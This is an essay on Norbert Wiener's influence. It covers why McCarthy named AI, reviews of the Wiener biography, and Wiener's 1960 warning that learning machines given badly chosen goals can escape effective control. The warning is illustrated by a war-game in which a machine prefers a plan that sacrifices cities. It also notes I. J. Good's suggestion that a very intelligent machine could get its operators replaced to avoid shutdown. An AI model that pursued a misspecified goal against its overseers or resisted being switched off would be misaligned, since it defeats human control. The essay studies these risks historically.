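The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal for a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. The mathematician John McCarthy chose it, and his explanations for the choice varied. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalled collecting papers on intelligent machines with Shannon, who insisted on a modest title, *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so for the summer meeting he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" and name the goal openly. He doesn't mention Wiener in this account. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said only that he "had to call it something".

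In a review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that one of his reasons for the new name was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics was misguided in concentrating on analog feedback, and he didn't want to have to either treat Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

These explanations are compatible, since McCarthy called the wish to avoid cybernetics only one of his reasons. But all of them date from at least three decades after the event, and in 1987 McCarthy warned that he was relying on memory and that a historian was needed. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, later examined unpublished archives and found that the relations between these fields in the 1950s were complex.

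McCarthy and his allies had a real scientific disagreement with the cyberneticians. Cyberneticians typically built devices that sensed an error and corrected it, while McCarthy's side wanted to write programs for general-purpose computers. At Dartmouth, for instance, Marvin Minsky proposed that a program for proving geometry theorems should check a diagram first and try to prove only statements that were true in it. McCarthy said that neither Wiener nor McCulloch thought of programming as the key to machine intelligence. Minsky, who had known Wiener, told McCarthy that Wiener had not influenced him because he disagreed with Wiener's ideas. Wiener and McCulloch would have been on the losing side of this question even if they had stayed friends.

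McCarthy's remark about a guru gives some support to the biographers' argument that Wiener's personality badly hurt cybernetics. McCarthy, a founder of the rival field, says he chose its name partly to avoid Wiener, but his remark has nothing to do with Margaret.

Researchers in the new field of AI also had no objection to military money. In 1958, McCarthy and Minsky asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch for an AI project at MIT. Jerome Wiesner, who ran the electronics laboratory, also offered them six graduate students he had promised to support from a large joint-services contract but didn't know what to do with. A few years later, the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, set up an office to fund computer science. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had urged it to do so, arguing that the military was building huge command systems without supporting the science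 they depended on. Licklider, who had taken part in the Macy conferences, headed the office and considered AI worth funding.

The anthropologist Genevieve Bell argues in *Why we need a cybernetic future* that "artificial intelligence" replaced "cybernetics" from 1956, and that several ideas were lost as a result, including the idea that people should question the world they are making. This puts the change too early, since cybernetics was still booming and two of the most productive people at that year's Dartmouth workshop, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, went on calling their own work "complex information processing" for years. But she is probably right about the loss. Umpleby says that AI researchers and cyberneticians had little to do with each other after Dartmouth, so a student of AI in the 1960s had no particular reason to read Wiener on automation.

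### What reviewers made of the biography

Reviewers mostly liked the portrait of Wiener but disagreed about nearly everything else. Davis, who as a student had thought Wiener a laughable eccentric, recommended the book to anyone looking for "the human face of the man", although he found the account of Wiener's moods almost embarrassingly detailed. Krantz complained about how little mathematics the book contained but granted that it gave a keen sense of what Wiener had been like from childhood to old age.

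Mark Williams was much harsher in MIT Technology Review. He thought the authors were "unable to think deeply or write well", and as evidence he quoted a sentence from the opening page about a "dark hero who has fallen through the cracks in the information age". He has a point about that sentence, though Publishers Weekly quoted the same phrase to show how compelling and readable the book was. The Cybernetics Society's *Recent Reviews of "Dark Hero of the Information Age"* includes the Publishers Weekly review, but the page is a collection of praise, so it is a poor guide to the average opinion.

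Brown's criticism is more useful for judging the argument. Margaret dominates the book up to 1951 and then largely disappears as it turns to Wiener's travels in India and the Soviet Union. If she had enough power over him to end the most important collaboration of his later career, readers would want to know how she used it over the next thirteen years. Brown could not tell from the book whether she mattered to Wiener's later work.

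Mathematicians reviewed the biography at length. Ramesh Gangolli's review in *The American Mathematical Monthly* in October 2006 ran to eight pages, and G. L. Alexanderson's in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* the same year ran to four. A later review of Wiener's autobiographies for the Mathematical Association of America calls Siegelman's book "valuable" and advises readers to consult the biographies because Wiener left several important facts about himself out of his own books.

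Clive Thompson's review in The New York Times ended by calling Wiener "smaller than history". A reader wrote in to object that Thompson had missed Wiener's main contribution, which was to promote "the human use of human beings", and that cybernetics was "alive and well". *New Scientist* also considered the warnings most important, and praised Conway and Siegelman for emphasising Wiener's attempts to alert the public and politicians to what technology might do.

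## What did Wiener warn about machines given the wrong purpose, and did the book carry that warning into histories of AI risk?

Wiener's main argument about the purposes people give machines began as a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Those who believed this tended to assume that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. They dismissed the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's day had supplied only power, whereas the new ones did some of the thinking.

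### Programs that beat their programmers

Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives a numerical weight to features such as captured pieces and mobility, adds up the total for each legal move, and plays the move with the highest total. An opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the same trick every time. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. Now and then it stops playing, works out which weights best fit the games it won rather than those it lost or drew, and resumes with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, a checkers program could clearly outplay the person who had written it, though it was still clumsy in the endgame. Chess programs played only at the level of a fair amateur.

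The programmer had chosen the factors but not the final weights, and could not foresee the resulting tactics. Wiener concluded that such machines escaped "completely effective control". He allowed that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but worried that they would understand it too late, so that their criticism would be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". He did not say that the machines were more intelligent than people, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

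Wiener explained the danger in terms of feedback. Someone who supervises a machine is part of a loop and needs both a way to change the machine's course and information about when to change it. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles, but they cannot stand up because they cannot feel where their legs are. An operator with a hand on the off switch can be in a similar position if the machine works faster than the operator can follow.

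He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The example is slightly odd, because the owner would have avoided bankruptcy by visiting the warehouse once a month. But it shows that a machine doesn't have to be very fast to get out of hand if nobody is checking on it.

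### Winning a war on points

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would help to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. A checkers program learns from real games, and he thought good commanders learned in a similar way. Nelson, for example, could take risks against continental navies because their record had shown him how inexperienced they were. No such record exists for nuclear war, and fighting enough wars to create one would probably wipe out humanity. The weapons would also have changed by then. The machine would have to practise on war games, so somebody would have to write the rules for winning.

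Suppose the rules give ten points for each enemy base destroyed. Plan A destroys nine bases and scores 90, but the enemy retaliates and destroys six of the home country's cities. Plan B destroys seven bases, scores 70 and loses no cities. The machine chooses Plan A, because the rules do not count lost cities. If the rules took off 15 points for each city lost, Plan A would score zero and the machine would choose Plan B. But somebody has to think of the cities and set a large enough penalty for losing them. With a penalty of two points per city, Plan A would still win by 78 to 70.

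More practice would not correct the mistake, because the machine adjusts its weights to fit the games it has won, and under these rules Plan A counts as a win. Practice would make it better at finding plans like Plan A. A weak program might never have found that plan, so the same bad rules become more dangerous as the machine improves. The anti-aircraft gun had a similar limitation, since its feedback loop could not correct a bad prediction.

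Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. If a general reads Plan A before anyone launches anything, bad rules waste only an afternoon's work, but nobody can rewrite them in time if the machine launches the missiles itself. The largest gap in the paper is that Wiener said little about how to make sure of a purpose in advance.

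Wiener wrote that fifty years in the development of science are like a day in the life of one person, so a scientist who hopes that research will serve human ends can only partly check whether it does. He also rejected the assumption that people should always use new powers as quickly as possible.

### Does the argument need a machine with a will?

The paper also compares machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that many clever Greek philosophers had ended up controlling the duller Romans who owned them.

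The slave comparison is weaker than the war-game argument, because the Greek had aims of his own before anyone enslaved him, while the checkers program had only the aim of winning. The comparison is still partly right. Anyone who wants intelligent help has to let the helper choose some of the means, and so gives up a little control, though far less than a master whose slave dominates him.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written a learning checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In the extract on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions derived from those by the programmer's rules. Anyone who thought otherwise, he wrote, must believe either in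 magic or that the human will is an illusion.

Even if Samuel is right about all of this, the machine would still choose Plan A. The programmer's intention, as specified in advance, was to destroy as many bases as possible, and Plan A is a subsidiary intention that follows from it. The programmer specified the wrong goal. The war-game argument requires a goal, a machine that is good at finding ways to reach it, and people who cannot intervene soon enough. Only the comparison with the Greek slave seems to require that the machine have a will.

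Wiener had partly invited the reply with his choice of stories. He wanted tales in which magic grants wishes literally, but one he picked was the *Arabian Nights* story of a genie who has a will of his own, and a malicious one, having vowed to destroy whoever frees him. W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" suits the argument much better, because the paw doesn't need to want anything to cause harm. A man wishes on it for £200, and soon afterwards a factory official brings him exactly that sum as consolation for the death of his son, who has been killed in the machinery.

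Samuel also repeated the claim that Wiener had set out to refute, that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in. This is true in the sense that the program's moves all followed from its instructions and its experience. But a programmer who loses to the program evidently could not predict its moves. Samuel's claim is more convincing as a point about who is to blame for what a machine does. Wiener had already agreed with that in 1952, when he wrote that the machine's dangers were not those of an independent will but of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

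That sentence appears in Samuel's (1981) comments on Wiener's 1952 paper, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, apparently written for Pesi Masani's edition of Wiener's collected works. Samuel found the older paper mostly level-headed and thought that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation. Wiener had changed his mind about what computers could do. In 1952 he expected them to stay severely limited compared with the brain, whereas by 1981, Samuel pointed out, chips with a million circuit elements on a square centimetre were in prospect. But the sentence about human stupidity could have gone into the 1960 paper unaltered. Asked in U.S. News & World Report's interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might some day get the upper hand, Wiener said that there was definitely a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness".

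Samuel never changed his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and nearly twenty years later he judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He had good grounds for saying that computers had done a great deal of good by then, but that does not answer an argument about what happens when people give a badly chosen goal to a machine they cannot stop in time.

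### The golem in Boston

Wiener returned to these questions in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), subtitled *A Comment on Certain Points Where Cybernetics Impinges on Religion*. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure brought to life to serve its maker. The Marginalian (2019) quotes the book's warning that machines may help us only if we meet heavy demands on our honesty and intelligence. Wiener wrote that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock in which we can lie down" while robot slaves wait on us.

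Conway and Siegelman discussed the golem in their June 2014 keynote to an engineers' conference in Boston. According to Technology and Society's *21CW*, the meeting marked 120 years since Wiener's birth and 50 since his death. In the abridged text on Technology and Society, they call the golem a timely metaphor for self-acting intelligent technology. They say Wiener warned that, without perfect programming and tireless human oversight, such technology would prove "a two-edged sword" and eventually wound its users badly.

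The keynote does not mention the 1960 paper, and its summary leaves out Wiener's most important point there, that an alert operator with a working off switch could still not know in time that the machine needed switching off. "Tireless" oversight sounds like a matter of effort, which would not be enough in that case.

Conway and Siegelman also said in their conference keynote that today's robots have "exactly the kinds of autonomous learning and self-programming capacities" that worried Wiener most, but they didn't name any such robot. The remark comes in a passage about jobs, straight after a claim by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT that automation was destroying jobs faster than it created them. On weapons, Conway and Siegelman criticised intelligent cyberwarfare systems for their "penchant for tragic errors". Plan A would not be an error of that kind, because the machine would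 be doing just what its rules rewarded. The biographers' remedy is for scientists and engineers to take more moral responsibility, which is closer to Wiener's 1947 letter about missiles than to his 1960 paper.

The conference's call for papers, *CfP Norbert Wiener in the 21st Century conference*, invited work on similar topics, including automation and digital labour, cyberwarfare, information ethics and critiques of intellectual property. By 2023 the series had held four meetings, and the report of the fourth, a workshop, is called *The Future of Work in the Age of Automation*.

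### Who cites the book, and who cites Wiener?

Citations tend to understate the biography's influence, because a writer could learn of the 1960 paper from the biography and cite only the paper. Even allowing for that, early writing on AI risk shows very little trace of the book.

Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), published seven years after the biography, gives a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, from Butler in 1863 to 1993. The timeline has no entry for Wiener, and the references include neither his works nor the biography. Muehlhauser credits Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947) with the idea that machines could cause terrible results by following their instructions. Williamson's machines have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, so they meddle in every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

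Williamson came first, by thirteen years, but Wiener probably deserved his own entry. The timeline includes a 1970 argument by the statistician I. J. Good that switching off the power may not work, because a very intelligent machine could get its operators replaced. Wiener had given a simpler reason ten years earlier. Even if the machine does not resist, its operators may not know in time that they should switch it off.

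Wiener does appear in a comment below the timeline, where lukeprog quotes Versenyi's 1974 paper *Can Robots Be Moral?* Versenyi discusses Wiener's "slave paradox" and argues that robots could be perfectly safe only if people knew exactly what they wanted, now and in every future situation. So at least one writer was extending Wiener's argument three decades before the biography.

The next year Jonah Sinick researched Wiener for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote two posts drawing on different material. His post on jobs, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, relies mostly on a paper titled *Some Notes on Wiener's Concerns...*, which he calls recent but whose author he doesn't name. According to one passage he quotes, more than a million factory workers lost their jobs to the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Walter Reuther's union. The paper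 partly overlaps with the biography and may well draw on it, but Sinick's quotations omit the references that would show whether it does.

For Wiener's warning about machine purpose, Sinick went to Wiener's own paper. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* quotes the passages on the war game, the sorcerer's apprentice and the slave, and does not mention the biography. Sinick was "struck by the strong overlap" with later discussions of AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He seems to have been discovering a forerunner, which suggests that people around the institute had largely reached these ideas without Wiener's help. The discovery did not change much. When a reader of the post on jobs argued from Wiener's own texts that by 1960 Wiener had meant machines with general intelligence, Sinick replied that he hadn't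 gone deeply into the case because he had decided it was not very relevant.

Wiener's own words have since become much better known among people who work on AI. John Brockman built the essay collection *Possible Minds* (2019) around Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell titled his chapter "The Purpose Put into the Machine", a phrase from Wiener's 1960 paper, and quotes the paper again in *Human Compatible* (2019).

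In *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2019), another contributor to the collection, also draws on Wiener's books. He credits Wiener with seeing that a machine can predict what people will do because, for example, a pilot's habits show up in the path of the aeroplane. But he thinks Wiener failed to foresee technology that organises itself from the bottom up because he emphasised control. That criticism fits the books of 1948 and 1950 better than the 1960 paper, in which the problem starts with programs that adjust their own weights.

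Other readers did not need the biography either. Seven months after Wiener died, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, October 1964), a long feature in *Fortune*, opened with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Wiener had used the same story, but it was much older than he was, so Burck may not have taken it from him. In computer ethics, *Ethical challenges to citizens of 'The automatic Age'* (2004) described Wiener's predictions of machines that learn, reason and play games a year before Conway and Siegelman's book appeared. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* also presents him as having seen the ethical side of computing soon after the war.

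One of Wiener's warnings reached the public only in 2013, eight years after the biography. He wrote the essay "The Machine Age" in 1949, but it stayed unpublished until after a researcher, Anders Fernstedt, found it in December 2012. The New York Times reporter John Markoff then introduced extracts from it in the newspaper. In one, Wiener predicts "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories use the new machines while valuing human beings as they already do.

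People who cite the biography itself tend to cite it for details of Wiener's life. Umpleby uses it to explain the break of 1951, and Adamson, who writes at length about Wiener's politics, cites it for the Soviet attacks on cybernetics.
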